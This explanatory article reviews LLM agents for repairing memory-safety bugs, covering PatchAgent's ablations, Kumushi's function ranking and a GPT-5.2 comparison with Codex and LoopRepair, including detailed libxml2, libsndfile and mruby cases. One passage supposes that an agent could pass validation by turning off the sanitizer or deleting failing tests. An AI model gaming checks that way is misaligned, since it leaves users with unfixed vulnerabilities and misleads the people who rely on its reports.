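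**Chain compression** automates steps that need no judgement, such as calls 2 to 4 in the wasm3 example. The models sometimes stopped looking up code too early and wrote a patch from incomplete information. PatchAgent uses two rules to prevent this. After the model views code, PatchAgent looks up names near the lines in the sanitizer report. When a lookup finds a definition, PatchAgent also fetches the code there and looks up that code's dependencies, up to a fixed number of steps.

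**Report purification** rewrites the sanitizer report before the model sees it. A parser deletes memory addresses and shadow bytes, recalculates figures such as the block size and access offset, explains technical terms, and adds repair suggestions. In the wasm3 run, the plain agent had overlooked the report's mention of `c_operations`.

**Counterexample feedback** adds failed patches to the next prompt and tells the model not to write similar ones. Yu and colleagues illustrate it with another gpac bug, where the program copies a text that may be null into `name[i]`. The models kept adding a null check that set `name[i]` to null when the text was null. The program then crashes elsewhere, because other code passes `name[i]` to `strlen`, which can't handle null. The right patch stores an empty string. Null checks are such a common fix that the models kept writing this one even at a setting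 that makes their output more random.

To find out what each mechanism contributes, Yu and colleagues switched them off one at a time, using GPT-4o on a sample of 75 bugs. Even this reduced test cost over $1,500. The table gives the share of bugs repaired:

| Version | All bugs | Overflows | Use-after-free, double and invalid free | Null dereference and arithmetic errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete PatchAgent | 77.3% | 72.7% | 63.6% | 100% |
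| Without counterexample feedback | 70.7% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 100% |
| Without report purification | 64.0% | 63.6% | 27.3% | 88.9% |
| Without chain compression | 62.7% | 60.0% | 36.4% | 88.9% |
| Without auto correction | 38.7% | 41.8% | 9.1% | 55.6% |

Auto correction matters most by far, though it has little to do with understanding bugs. Without it, GPT-4o struggled even to write a patch in the correct format. An editing tool that replaces one exact string with another would avoid much of this trouble because it needs no line numbers.

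Report purification and chain compression are each worth about ten bugs. They seem to help most with use-after-free and related errors, but the percentages imply that the sample had only 11 of these, so the drop from 63.6% to 27.3% is a drop from seven repairs to three. The five bugs that counterexample feedback adds could be chance. (In every row except the last, the overall figure is also two bugs higher than the three categories add up to.)

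### The 178 bugs and the headline result

Yu and colleagues assembled a dataset of 178 bugs from 30 open-source projects, and later studies have reused it. The projects range in size from a Markdown parser with 7,100 lines of code to radare2, a reverse-engineering tool with 841,300. Of the bugs, 80 came from OSS-Fuzz, 70 from Huntr (a platform for reporting vulnerabilities), and 28 from the set used to test ExtractFix. Most are overflows (125), and the rest are use-after-free, double-free and invalid-free errors (23), null dereferences (23), and arithmetic errors such as division by zero (7). Two projects, gpac and radare2, account for 52 of the bugs.

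For almost half of the bugs, the functions on the crash stack together contain at least 800 lines of code. Most of the crashing runs execute between 10 million and 100 million instructions, so a complete record of a run would be far too long for a model to read.

Every bug comes with a PoC input and the project's functional tests. The best-known result, a repair rate of over 90%, counts a bug as repaired if at least one of five models produced a patch that passed `validate`. No single model did as well:

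| Model | Repaired, of 178 | Use-after-free, double and invalid free, of 23 | Average cost per repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 151 (84.8%) | 14 | $2.15 |
| GPT-4o | 139 (78.1%) | 13 | $1.75 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 128 (71.9%) | 9 | $0.10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 126 (70.8%) | 11 | $1.29 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 108 (60.7%) | 8 | $0.82 |
| At least one of the five | 164 (92.1%) | 20 | $6.11 |

Together the models repaired 20 of the 23 use-after-free and related errors, but the best one alone repaired 14, so the combined result makes these errors look easier to repair than they are. PatchAgent repaired all 28 ExtractFix bugs. ExtractFix itself repaired 16, and on 5 more it stopped the crash but broke the tests.

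A repair took about 29 minutes with GPT-4 Turbo and around 45 with most of the other models. Validation took at least 74% of that time, and looking up code took less than 2%. A wrong patch therefore adds much more time than extra code lookups, because it has to be validated before it can be rejected.

The agent submitted 33,336 wrong patches in the main experiment, or about 37 for each combination of a bug and a model. Of these, 45% had syntax errors and 49% failed the security test. The remaining 6%, roughly 1,900 patches or about three for every successful repair, stopped the crash but failed the project's tests.

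The results therefore depend heavily on the tests, whose quality varies widely. The dataset has 35,062 tests for wasm3 but only 2 for sleuthkit, a forensics toolkit with five of the bugs. In projects with so few tests, some of the accepted patches have probably broken something. Yu and colleagues define a patch as correct if it passes these checks, and they ran no fuzzing on the accepted patches, so the 92% is a rate of plausible patches. They acknowledge the limits of such checks, and some of them examined those limits further in a later study of patch validation.

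Two smaller trials give some evidence from outside the main dataset. GPT-4 Turbo's training data ended in December 2023, so Yu and colleagues gave it ten vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024, whose fixes it could not have memorised. It repaired eight, roughly in line with its 71% on the main dataset. They also sent ten patches to four open-source projects. Maintainers had merged seven when the paper appeared, and the other three were still under review.

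### Where PatchAgent stalls

One of the two failures among the 2024 vulnerabilities was a null dereference, a type of bug that PatchAgent otherwise handled well. When wasm3 is given a malicious file, it can fail during start-up and jump to a shared block of code that prints an error message and releases resources. The message can be null, and the program then crashes when it computes the message's length. PatchAgent added a null check, but the sanitizer then reported a different error.

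The shared code runs after many kinds of failure, and each leaves the program's resources in a different state. A proper fix requires checking every place that can raise an error. Replaying the input showed that the patch had fixed only a symptom, because the same input then triggered another error.

Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, looked for such failures systematically. They ran PatchAgent ten times on each bug in the dataset, as groundwork for a system of their own called Kumushi, against which they later tested PatchAgent with a newer model. It failed on 24 bugs in all ten runs. They then compared what the agent had read and edited with the location of the developers' fix:

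- For 9 bugs, it never found or examined the right location.
- For 9, it looked at the right line at first but then edited somewhere else.
- For 6, it stayed at the right line, but its patches did not compile or did not stop the crash.

In 15 of the 24 cases, the agent had already read the code that needed to change, so better search tools alone would not have fixed those bugs. The heavier analysis LoopRepair uses did not help with the other nine either, because its symbolic execution engine, KLEE, failed to run on any of the 24 programs.

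The 24 failures also include only those that the automatic checks caught. If the agent moved from the right line to the crash site and added a guard there that passed the checks, the bug counts as repaired.

Wang and colleagues illustrate drift with a heap overflow in hunspell, a spell checker. PatchAgent found the right place for the fix but then patched a wrong place nearby. They attribute the mistake to irrelevant code that had built up in the model's context, the text it reads before writing its next step.

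The crash is in `cpdpat_check`, a function for languages that join words into compounds. A dictionary can forbid certain letter combinations where two words join. For example, Hunspell's test file *checkcompoundpattern.aff* forbids "nny" followed by "ny". `compound_check` calls `cpdpat_check` with a word and the position of the join.

Google's *Fix heap buffer overflow in AffixMgr::compound_check* (2023) describes a related bug, in which the position of the joint can move past the end of the word and make every later access through it invalid. The fix adds a comparison with the word's length in eight places in `compound_check`, only two of which protect calls to `cpdpat_check`. An agent reading this function sees the same position in many expressions, and a guard looks reasonable at each of them.

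Two of PatchAgent's mechanisms may make drift more likely. Auto correction widens the ranges of code that the model looks up, and chain compression fetches definitions that the model did not look up. Both raised the repair rate in the test on 75 bugs, where missing information was evidently the more common problem. But they also add code to the context, which may already contain enough information for a bug like the one in hunspell.

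## Kumushi: ranking suspect functions before the agent starts

PatchAgent's persistent failures came mostly from missing the right code or drifting away from it. Kumushi, which Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, tries to prevent both before the agent's first step. It collects functions that might contain the root cause, scores them, and puts the 20 best candidates into the agent's opening prompt. (The name combines a Hawaiian word for "root" or "teacher" with a Chinese one for "teacher".)

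### Collecting suspects from many crashes

CodeRover-S logs the functions that run on the PoC input, while Kumushi logs those that run on many related crashing inputs. To generate them, Kumushi gives the PoC input to the fuzzer AFL++, which runs for up to 12 hours in crash exploration mode. In this mode, which comes from the older fuzzer AFL, the fuzzer mutates inputs that already crash the program and keeps only the results that still crash it.

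*AURORA* (Blazytko, Schlögel and colleagues, 2020) observed that crashing variants of one input tend to trigger the same bug along different paths. Kumushi builds on this observation by replaying each variant with function hooks like those of CodeRover-S. Every function that runs before a crash or appears on the original crash stack becomes a candidate.

This method has two weaknesses. A mutated input may trigger a different bug, so Kumushi gives less weight to functions that appear in only a minority of the runs. Some functions, such as the one that opens the file, also appear in every crashing run because they run whether or not the program crashes. Comparing crashing runs with clean ones, as *ContraFix* does, would identify these functions. Wang and colleagues describe only crashing runs, but their agent's prompt mentions a score for how strongly a function's coverage correlates with crashes,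 which would need some clean runs.

Kumushi then uses CodeQL, GitHub's tool for searching source code with database-like queries, to add functions that may matter even if they never ran. One query finds the variables in the crash-site function whose values flow into the crash line. Another lists all functions in the project that read or write variables with a matching name and kind of access. Following data through the whole program would be more precise, but Wang and colleagues considered it impractical for 178 bugs.

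A separate search follows calls from up to ten functions on the crash stack, both up to their callers and down to the functions they call. For overflows and use-after-free errors, the starting points include functions on the allocation stack, and for use-after-free errors, also those on the free stack. Kumushi ranks functions by how many starting points they can be reached from and keeps the top 300. It breaks ties by the number of calls that lead to the function, then by the shortest distance from any starting point.

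Fuzzing adds nothing for the image parser. Mutated widths and heights still cause overflows, but the program always stops on line 6 after running the same four functions. Even when a variant sets the inversion flag, the program stops before it reaches `invert`. The CodeQL queries should find `invert`, because it reads `width` and `pixels`, and the write on line 6 depends on both. An agent that reads `invert` can see that it has the same loop over the same buffer and that a guard in `fill_row` wouldn't be enough.

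### Turning evidence into a score

The pool can now contain hundreds of functions. Kumushi removes functions very unlikely to contain the bug, such as the fuzzing harness, test code and standard library functions like `malloc`. Each remaining function has tags that record how it entered the pool: on the crash stack, on the allocation or free stack, in a variant's run, through a data dependency, or at the location the report gives for the affected object.

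Each tag has a weight, which depends on the type of crash. For a use-after-free, the free stack counts most. For a null dereference, the crash stack does. Simply adding the weights would count some evidence twice, because the allocation stack, the free stack and the object's origin all describe the history of the same block. Wang and colleagues therefore group related tags into families and calculate a score for each family *f*:

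`s_f = min(c_f, w1 + α × (w2 + w3 + …))`

Here `w1` is the largest weight among the function's tags in that family, and `w2`, `w3` and so on are the others in descending order. The factor α is less than 1, so additional tags from the same family add only a little. The cap `c_f` limits what one family can contribute.

The family scores are then combined with a formula called noisy-OR:

`s = 1 − (1 − s_1) × (1 − s_2) × …`

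with one factor per family. If each family score is the probability that this evidence correctly points to the bug, then `1 − s_f` is the probability that it misleads. Multiplying these gives the probability that all the evidence misleads, provided that the families are independent.

The paper's example is a function called `do_close` in a use-after-free. It is on the crash stack (weight 0.85), the free stack (0.90) and the allocation stack (0.65). With α = 0.25, a cap of 0.95 for the allocation family and 0.97 for the crash family, the calculation is:

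- Allocation family: min(0.95, 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.65) = min(0.95, 1.0625) = 0.95
- Crash family: min(0.97, 0.85) = 0.85
- Combined: 1 − (1 − 0.95) × (1 − 0.85) = 1 − 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.9925

A function that is only on the crash stack scores 0.85, and one with nothing but allocation-family tags can't score above 0.95. Wang and colleagues conclude that no amount of evidence from one family can outweigh evidence from two. Their own weights allow exceptions, as the third row of this table shows:

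| Function appears on | Allocation family | Crash family | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash, free and allocation stacks | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.9925 |
| Free and allocation stacks | 0.95 | none | 0.95 |
| Crash and allocation stacks | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.9475 |
| Crash stack only | none | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The exception hardly matters in practice, since both functions would probably make a list of 20. The assumption of independence is more doubtful. Any function on the crash stack has run, so the stack and the log of executed functions partly overlap. The scores are best treated as a way to sort the candidates, not as probabilities.

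The ranking works well for the image parser. `parse_image` is on both the crash stack and the allocation stack, while `fill_row` and `fill_canvas` are only on the crash stack. The weights for overflows may differ from those in the example, but `parse_image`, which contains line 23, should rank first.

A function that returned before the crash, such as `skip_name` in the Kamailio bug, tends to rank lower because it can't get the heavily weighted crash-stack tag. It can get only lighter tags, for having run or for handling related data, and other functions have those too. A second pass helps a little. Kumushi reorders the lower part of the list to prefer source files that aren't represented yet, so that the agent doesn't get 20 neighbouring functions from the same file.

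### The agent's tools and instructions

The agent receives the sanitizer report, the ranked functions with their code, and a long set of instructions, which Wang and colleagues print in full. It works on a fresh copy of the project and has eight tools:

| Tool | Job |
|---|---|
| `get_rca_results` | Shows the code of candidates that the prompt lists only briefly |
| `view_function` | Shows a function, the functions it calls and its global variables |
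| `read_source_file` | Shows other code, such as structure definitions and macros |
| `search_functions` | Finds functions by name, or searches the source text if no name matches |
| `list_functions_in_file` | Lists the functions that a file defines |
| `edit_file` | Replaces an exact piece of text with another |
| `validate_patch` | Builds the program with ASan, replays the PoC input and runs the tests |
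| `revert_edits` | Discards all edits |

Because `edit_file` matches text, the agent doesn't have to produce the line numbers that caused PatchAgent so much trouble. But no tool prints a variable or the bytes of the PoC input, so on the image parser the agent wouldn't be able to decode the width of 300 and the height of 219. It would have to suspect the 16-bit type based on the code and the 164-byte block in the report.

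The instructions amount to this procedure:

1. Read the ranked functions, especially those that several analyses selected.
2. Work out from the report which memory operation failed and which value or pointer was wrong.
3. Read the functions on the crash stack. Look further up for the origin of the bad data, and also read the functions that they call, since the bug may be in a helper.
4. Look up related structures, macros and allocation code.
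5. Before editing, state a hypothesis: the failed operation, the path the bad data took, the function with the root cause, and the smallest fix and why it works.
6. Make all the related edits, then validate them together.
7. If validation fails, read the error, return to the code and form a new hypothesis before the next edit.
8. If the same crash persists after two or more different fixes and the approach looks wrong, revert everything and start again.

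The agent should make at least five to eight tool calls before its first edit, and a run ends after at most 150 turns. Batching saves time because each validation takes about 30 seconds.

Steps 7 and 8, a response to the drift that Wang and colleagues saw in PatchAgent, instruct the agent not to give up a sound approach because of a build error. In the run on the image parser, widening the type broke the build at first because line 26 still used the old variable. An agent could conclude that the idea was wrong and add the guard on line 5, which builds immediately. Under Kumushi's instructions, it should correct line 26 instead.

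The prompt also ranks the possible fixes:

1. Make the program pass on and handle an error that it currently ignores, or add a check that is missing on that path.
2. Correct the code that creates or accepts the bad data.
3. Add a guard at the crash site, but only if the agent can't find the cause further up.

Invalid input should produce an error, since silently changing it to an allowed value can cause problems later. Enlarging a buffer is forbidden because it usually hides a bug.

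These rules suit many parsers, where the mistake is often a missing check. They fit the image parser less well because the correct fix there makes the buffer larger, and an agent that follows the ban too literally could avoid that fix. The preference for returning errors could also lead it to reject every image with more than 65,535 pixels, even if the format allows them. The prompt mentions wrong size calculations elsewhere as a possible cause, so a good model would probably understand the difference, but the rules still encourage adding checks.

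Finally, the agent may edit only the project's source files, not build scripts, test scripts or files such as `Makefile`. Otherwise, it could pass validation by turning off the sanitizer or removing a failing test. If the build was broken before any edits, the agent should report the problem and leave it alone. Wang and colleagues describe the editing restriction only as an instruction, and mention no technical block in `edit_file`.

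### Stopping at the first pass

Once `validate_patch` reports that all checks have passed, the agent must finish without improving, simplifying or revalidating the patch. The rule saves money and protects a working patch from needless changes, but it also makes the first passing patch final, even if that patch is shallow.

How much this matters depends on the checks. `validate_patch` replays one crashing input and runs the project's tests, but some projects in this dataset have very few tests. The replay passes if the sanitizer reports nothing, even if the program exits with an error code. This is sensible because a parser should return an error for a broken file, but it also lets through a patch that makes the program exit too early, unless a test covers the case.

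If the agent tries the guard on line 5 of the image parser first, the run ends there. The agent might then notice that `invert` has the same problem, but it is no longer allowed to act on this. The only protection is the advice to explore first and prefer deeper fixes, and no check detects whether the agent has followed that advice badly.

Before the agent starts, Kumushi's fuzzer spends up to 12 hours collecting other inputs that crash the program. Kumushi uses these inputs only to help choose the functions in the prompt, but replaying them on each patch would be a stricter test. It would take little extra work, and if a patch failed, the agent would go back to the code.

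### Four systems on the same bugs

Wang and colleagues compared Kumushi with PatchAgent, LoopRepair and Codex on the 178 bugs from the PatchAgent study. Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent (not the 2021 model of the same name), received the PoC input, the tests and the source code, but no ranked functions or advice on what makes a good fix. All four systems used GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025.

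A patch counted as plausible if the patched program compiled, no longer crashed on the PoC input, passed the tests, and no longer crashed on any of the crashing variants found in 12 hours of fuzzing. The last check took place after the repair, so none of the agents could use its result.

| System | Plausible | Failed only the fuzzing check | No patch | Mean cost per bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumushi | 152 (85.4%) | 23 (12.9%) | 3 (1.7%) | $4.02 |
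| Codex | 153 (86.0%) | 21 (11.8%) | 4 (2.2%) | $0.86 |
| PatchAgent | 128 (71.9%) | 26 (14.6%) | 24 (13.5%) | $0.16 |
| LoopRepair | 4 (2.2%) | 1 (0.6%) | 173 (97.2%) | $0.30 |

"No patch" includes patches that did not compile, did not stop the original crash or broke the tests. The column before it is more interesting for root causes, because those patches passed everything except the variants. In these cases, the agent stopped the reported crash but left another way to trigger one.

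PatchAgent's 28% failure rate combines the two. Without the fuzzing check, it would have 154 successes, or 86.5%, only slightly more than the 84.8% it reached with Claude 3 Opus in the original study, which also did not use one. A much newer model seems to have helped PatchAgent surprisingly little, although the two studies may have given it different budgets.

Kumushi made 24 more plausible patches than PatchAgent, mostly because PatchAgent produced no patch for 24 bugs, compared with 3 for Kumushi. Among the patches that passed the replay and the tests, 17% of PatchAgent's and 13% of Kumushi's failed on a variant, a difference that could be due to chance. Kumushi's clearest advantage is therefore that it finds a passing patch more often, but these figures don't establish that its patches are more likely to fix the root cause.

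PatchAgent probably wouldn't catch up completely if it ran more often for the same money, since it had failed to fix 24 bugs in all ten of its earlier runs. Wang and colleagues attribute its missing patches mainly to searches that returned irrelevant code.

Wang and colleagues see Kumushi's lead over PatchAgent as confirmation that its localisation works. That is harder to accept given that Codex did just as well without it. Both systems succeeded on 144 bugs, Kumushi alone on 8 more and Codex alone on 9. A capable agent that can explore freely evidently finds enough of the relevant code to pass these checks. Wang and colleagues respond that the checks are too weak to separate the two systems, and the experts who later compared the patches did prefer Kumushi's more often. But Codex lacked both the ranked list and the advice on fixes, so comparing the systems can't show whether the list or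 the advice made the difference.

The fuzzing check is probably weaker than "12 hours of fuzzing" suggests. Crash exploration has to start from an input that crashes the program, and the PoC input no longer crashes it after a successful repair. The fuzzer must therefore have run on the original program, and the check then replayed the resulting variants on each patch. Wang and colleagues describe it that way in one passage.

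This can miss a second crash that the program can't reach until the first is patched. In the unpatched image parser, every crashing run stops on line 6, before line 28 reads the inversion flag. Setting the flag therefore doesn't change the path, and AFL++ discards mutations that leave the path unchanged. The collection might never include the one input that shows the guard fixes only a symptom. Fuzzing the patched program from the PoC input in the ordinary mode would have a much better chance of finding that input, because the program now runs far enough to read the flag.

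Kumushi's patches failed on the variants in this check about as often as Codex's, even though Kumushi may have had an advantage. Codex worked without any such variants, while Kumushi's first stage runs the same fuzzer as the check, in the same mode and for the same length of time, so its ranking already reflects the kind of variants used to test the patches.

### Why KLEE failed on almost every target

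LoopRepair's 2.2% is a poor measure of how well it writes patches, because it depends on KLEE to find suspect lines. KLEE's part of the system compiled on only 68 of the 178 targets and produced nothing usable on 63 of those, which left five bugs with any localisation. LoopRepair's results also include exactly five patches that passed the replay and the tests, and four of them were plausible.

Wang and colleagues don't break the failures down by cause, but KLEE's design makes several causes likely. KLEE interprets LLVM bitcode, an intermediate form between source code and machine code that the Clang compiler can produce, and can't run an ordinary compiled program. A repair tool therefore has to make each project's build system produce bitcode for the whole program. Cadar (2016), in *An Introduction to KLEE*, wrote that this was still "not trivial". LLVM also changes quickly and breaks compatibility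 with older tools, so a project that needs a recent compiler may not work with the LLVM version that KLEE supports.

A program that builds successfully for KLEE can still fail when KLEE runs it. KLEE needs a model of every operating-system function that the program calls, and it can't express floating-point arithmetic precisely in its formulas, which makes it awkward to use on image and audio libraries. It is mainly meant for C, but several projects in the dataset, such as hunspell and the 3D-model library assimp, are written in C++. It also runs programs much more slowly than a normal build does, because it interprets the code and keeps formulas.

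Ye and colleagues' original LoopRepair study left out the bugs on which the localiser had failed. Wang and colleagues counted those bugs as failures, which better reflects the results a user who wants a patch would get. Kumushi's hooks record only the names of the functions that ran, which is much less information than KLEE's formulas give, but they work on a normal build and take little enough computation to repeat for every variant.

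### What the ranking costs

Kumushi was by far the most expensive system. It used an average of about 1.1 million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write, and that providers charge for) per bug, nearly five times as many as Codex and 25 times as many as PatchAgent. Its long opening prompt and the required exploration probably account for much of this, since the model reprocesses the earlier conversation at each turn.

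A few difficult bugs raise the average. The median cost per bug was $1.86 with Kumushi and $0.47 with Codex. Dividing total cost by the number of plausible patches gives about $4.71 per patch for Kumushi, $1.00 for Codex and $0.22 for PatchAgent. The estimates come to roughly $3.60 per million tokens for every system, so they seem to assume one flat rate. Providers often charge less for text that the model has already processed, so Kumushi's real bill could be lower.

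These amounts cover only the model, not Kumushi's fuzzing, which takes up to 12 hours of machine time per bug, or up to 2,136 hours for the whole dataset. The delay may matter more than the price, because a maintainer who reports a crash in the morning could wait until evening for the agent to start, while Codex can start immediately. A service that already fuzzes the project continuously could save some of this time by reusing crashes it has collected. A shorter run might also be enough for many bugs, but Wang and colleagues give no results for other time limits.

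## Three bugs from crash to patch, and how experts judged the fixes

The automatic checks could not distinguish Kumushi from Codex, so Wang and colleagues had people read the patches. Wang and colleagues describe three of the bugs in detail. Kumushi made the better patch for the first two, and Codex for the third. They chose these bugs to illustrate their argument, so the cases can show how the two agents differ but not how often. The code fragments below are simplified and mostly use invented names.

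### libxml2: two patches to the same line

The parser in the XML library libxml2 keeps three pointers into the text it is reading: `base` at the start of the buffer, `end` at its end, and a cursor, `cur`, at the next character. If something goes badly wrong, such as a failed attempt to enlarge the buffer, the function `xmlHaltParser` stops the parser. It points all three at an empty string, which in C is a single zero byte:

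```c
p->state = HALTED;
p->cur = p->base = p->end = "";
```

The function `xmlParseNCNameComplex` reads names. When the next character is zero, it assumes that the buffer has run out. It moves the cursor back by the length of a character, asks for more data, and moves the cursor forward again:

```c
if (c == 0) {
    p->cur -= len;
    refill(p);                            /* may halt the parser */
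    if (p->state == HALTED) return NULL;
    p->cur += len;
    c = next_char(p, &len);
}
```

But the next character is also zero if the parser has already halted. The cursor is then at the start of an empty string, and the subtraction moves it one byte before that string. As in the wasm3 bug, ASan doesn't report the bad pointer itself. The function detects the halt and returns to `xmlParseQName`, which crashes when it reads the byte at the cursor to check for a colon. The bad state, the subtraction and the crash are in three different functions.

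A developer, Wellnhofer (2018), had already repaired these lines in *Fix buffer over-read in xmlParseNCNameComplex*, which dealt with a parser that halts during the refill. The code used to add `len` before it checked for a halt, which pushed the cursor past the end of the empty string, so he moved the addition below the check. His fix did not cover a parser that halts before the subtraction.

Codex started at the crash site and followed the calls to this function. It searched for other code that subtracts from the cursor, found none, and concluded that the bug was only here. It never opened `xmlHaltParser`, although the ASan report named the file that contains the empty string. Kumushi's ranking had used that detail to put `xmlHaltParser` into the opening prompt. Both agents then edited the same place. Codex tested for the halt:

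```c
if (p->state == HALTED) return NULL;
p->cur -= len;
refill(p);
if (p->state == HALTED) { p->cur = p->base; return NULL; }
```

Kumushi limited the step back:

```c
ptrdiff_t back = MIN(len, p->cur - p->base);
p->cur -= back;
refill(p);
if (p->state == HALTED) return NULL;
p->cur += back;
```

The study counts Kumushi's patch as a root-cause fix because the cursor can no longer move below `base`, whatever state the parser is in. It counts Codex's patch as a symptom fix because the patch relies on the state flag. If some code emptied the buffer before setting the flag, the subtraction would still go wrong.

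The two patches may be closer than these labels suggest, and a different reviewer could reasonably have given both the same one. In libxml2's *Fix xmlHaltParser*, the halting function sets the flag before it moves the cursor. If the benchmark's version does the same, the first line of Codex's patch catches every halt that goes through this function. Kumushi's patch lets a halted parser continue into the refill and works by clamping a value, which the study's own definitions list as a way to hide a bug.

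### libsndfile: the right check, found and dropped

The audio library libsndfile has a reader for IMA ADPCM, a compressed audio format. The audio data comes in blocks, and the file declares their size. Each block starts with a four-byte header per channel, which contains that channel's first sample. The rest of the block stores two samples per byte.

In an older version of the source by de Castro Lopo, the set-up function `ima_reader_init` calculates how many samples per channel fit into a block:

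`2 × (block size − 4 × channels) / channels + 1`

It rejects the file if the declared number of samples is different. But the decoding loop also relies on something that the set-up function doesn't check, because it always unpacks four bytes per channel at a time. For one channel, it amounts to this:

```c
int in = 4, out = 1;                      /* continue after the header */
while (in < block_size)
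    for (int k = 0; k < 4; k++) {
        uint8_t b = block[in++];
        samples[out++] = b & 15;
        samples[out++] = b >> 4;
    }
```

Suppose a file with one channel declares blocks of five bytes. One byte of data follows the header, so the formula gives three samples. If the file also declares three samples, it passes the check and gets room for three. The loop then reads four bytes and writes eight more samples after the first. This overflow can't happen if the data part of the block is a whole multiple of 4 × channels bytes.

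In that older version, the samples and the block share one heap allocation, so the first few stray writes only damage the block, and ASan stops the program at `samples[7]`. With nine-byte blocks, the loop writes six samples too many, but they all stay inside the allocation, so ASan reports nothing. A patch tested on a variant input with this block size would therefore pass even if it did nothing to prevent these writes.

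Kumushi's ranking put `ima_reader_init` first, above the decoding function named in the ASan report. The agent added the missing condition next to the existing check:

```c
int data = block_size - 4 * channels;
if (data < 0 || data % (4 * channels) != 0)
    return BAD_BLOCK_SIZE;
```

Codex had the same idea. After reading the loop and the set-up function, it wrote down the exact divisibility check. It then followed the calls around the decoding function and read the encoder, the code that fetches blocks, and the code that jumps to a position in the file. When it wrote the patch, the divisibility check was gone. Codex kept only the test that a block is at least as long as its headers, and it put guards in the loop:

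```c
        uint8_t b = block[in++];
        if (out < total) samples[out++] = b & 15;
        if (out < total) samples[out++] = b >> 4;
```

With these guards, libsndfile still opens the malformed file, while Kumushi's version returns an error. The guards, at least as Wang and colleagues print them, cover only the writes, so the loop still reads three bytes past the end of the five-byte block.

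Wang and colleagues attribute the dropped check to the irrelevant code that Codex read in between, the same explanation they gave for PatchAgent's drift on hunspell. The order of events fits that explanation, but this was a single run, and Codex might have kept the check in another.

Two patches for FFmpeg, another multimedia library, fix similar bugs with checks in different places. Korczynski (2026), in *avcodec/adpcm*, proposed a fix for a decoder that consumes 16 bytes per block when a file declares 8 channels and 9-byte blocks. Like Kumushi's patch, it makes the set-up function reject block sizes that don't divide evenly. Chang (2026), in *avcodec/adpcm*, with CodeMender as co-author, instead added a check that stops the loop once fewer than eight bytes of input are left. In that bug, a packet could be much shorter than the declared block size, for example 71 bytes instead of 16,384.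 A guard near the crash site is a symptom fix only if the program could have caught the mistake earlier. Here, the set-up function can't check the length of a packet that hasn't arrived yet, so the loop is a sensible place for the check.

### mruby: a jump into the middle of an instruction

mruby compiles a Ruby program to bytecode, a sequence of simple instructions stored as bytes, and a virtual machine then runs it. The PoC input for the third bug is one line of Ruby:

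`~(:regex or 1*1)`

The `or` returns its left side if that counts as true, and otherwise its right side. The compiler therefore emits a jump that skips the right side. It also simplifies constants, so `1*1` becomes an instruction that loads 1. The `~` operator inverts the bits of a number, which turns 1 into −2. To save a step, the compiler replaces "load 1" with "load −2".

That is wrong, because the program reaches `~` by two routes and the number 1 is there on only one of them. The replacement is also a byte longer. In this fragment, the offsets, the register and the final return are invented, and the instruction codes come from the table that mruby publishes:

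```
before   20: 07 01       load 1 into register 1
         22: 3D 01       return register 1       <- the jump goes here

after    20: 04 01 02    load -2 into register 1
         23: 3D 01       return register 1
```

The compiler had already set the jump target to 22. After the replacement, byte 22 is the `02` from the number −2. The virtual machine reads it as an instruction, and code 02 loads a constant from the literal pool, a table of the program's constants. The next two bytes, `3D 01`, become the operands, so the virtual machine tries to load constant number 1 into register 61. The pool has only one entry, number 0, so ASan reports a heap buffer overflow in the virtual machine.

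To guard against this, mruby's code generator, *codegen.c*, records the current position whenever it fills in a jump that lands there. `no_peephole()` checks for that record, and if it finds one, the compiler leaves the previous instruction unchanged. The functions that simplify addition, multiplication and other two-operand operators all call `no_peephole()`, but `gen_uniop`, which handles one-operand operators such as `~`, did not.

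Kumushi had no good way to find `gen_uniop`. The function finishes before the virtual machine runs its first instruction, and the only link between the two is an array of bytes, which the CodeQL queries can't follow. The log of executed functions doesn't help much, because the compiler's functions run for every Ruby program. The agent instead added a check on the index just before the virtual machine reads from the pool.

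This stops the reported crash, but the virtual machine still runs bytes that aren't instructions. If the expression ended in `3` instead of `1*1`, the stray byte in the fragment above would be `04`, the code for loading a negative number. The virtual machine would put −1 into register 61 without accessing the pool, so the new check would never apply.

Codex wrote a disassembler, a program that lists bytecode as readable instructions. In the listing, it found the one-byte shift, which it traced to the missing call to `no_peephole()`. Codex added the check just before the call to `gen_uniop`, while the developers had put it inside the function. Kumushi's agent could not have used this method, because none of its eight tools can run a program that the agent writes. A better ranking might still have helped, since an agent that reads `gen_uniop` next to its sibling functions could notice the missing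 line.

### How the raters worked

Wang and colleagues recruited eight graduate students with research experience in software security and more than a year of work on vulnerabilities. Three of them assessed each bug. They first ran the PoC input in a prepared environment and worked out the root cause from the crash report and the program's behaviour. They could consult the developers' patch but did not have to treat it as correct, because developers' fixes are often incomplete, as with the two libxml2 bugs.

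Each of the three raters then labelled every patch as a root-cause fix or a symptom fix, without seeing the others' labels, and the majority label became final. A patch that only made the crash less likely also counted as a symptom fix. The raters explained each label in writing and flagged patches with unrelated edits, such as reformatting or changes to neighbouring functions.

If both agents had a plausible patch for a bug, the raters also chose the better one according to fixed rules:

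- A root-cause fix beats a symptom fix.
- Between two root-cause fixes, the better one targets the defect more precisely. Unrelated edits count against a patch.
- Between two symptom fixes, the better one covers more of the ways in which the defect can cause a failure.

The raters knew the agents only as `tool_a` and `tool_b` until they had finished rating. These names seem to have stayed the same for all bugs, so a rater may have learned to recognise each agent's habits without knowing which agent it was.

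### What the raters found

| | Kumushi | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible patches | 152 | 153 |
| Root-cause fixes | 129 (84.9%) | 119 (77.8%) |
| Symptom fixes | 23 (15.1%) | 34 (22.2%) |
| Patches with unrelated edits | 43 (28.3%) | 33 (21.6%) |

All these patches had passed the replay, the tests and the variant inputs, but nearly one in five (57 of 305) fixed only the symptom. Kumushi fixed the root cause of 72% of all 178 bugs and Codex 67%, while their patches passed the automatic checks for 85% and 86%.

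The difference between the two agents is not statistically significant. A standard two-proportion test gives a p-value of about 0.11, meaning a gap at least this large would appear about 11% of the time if the agents were equally good.

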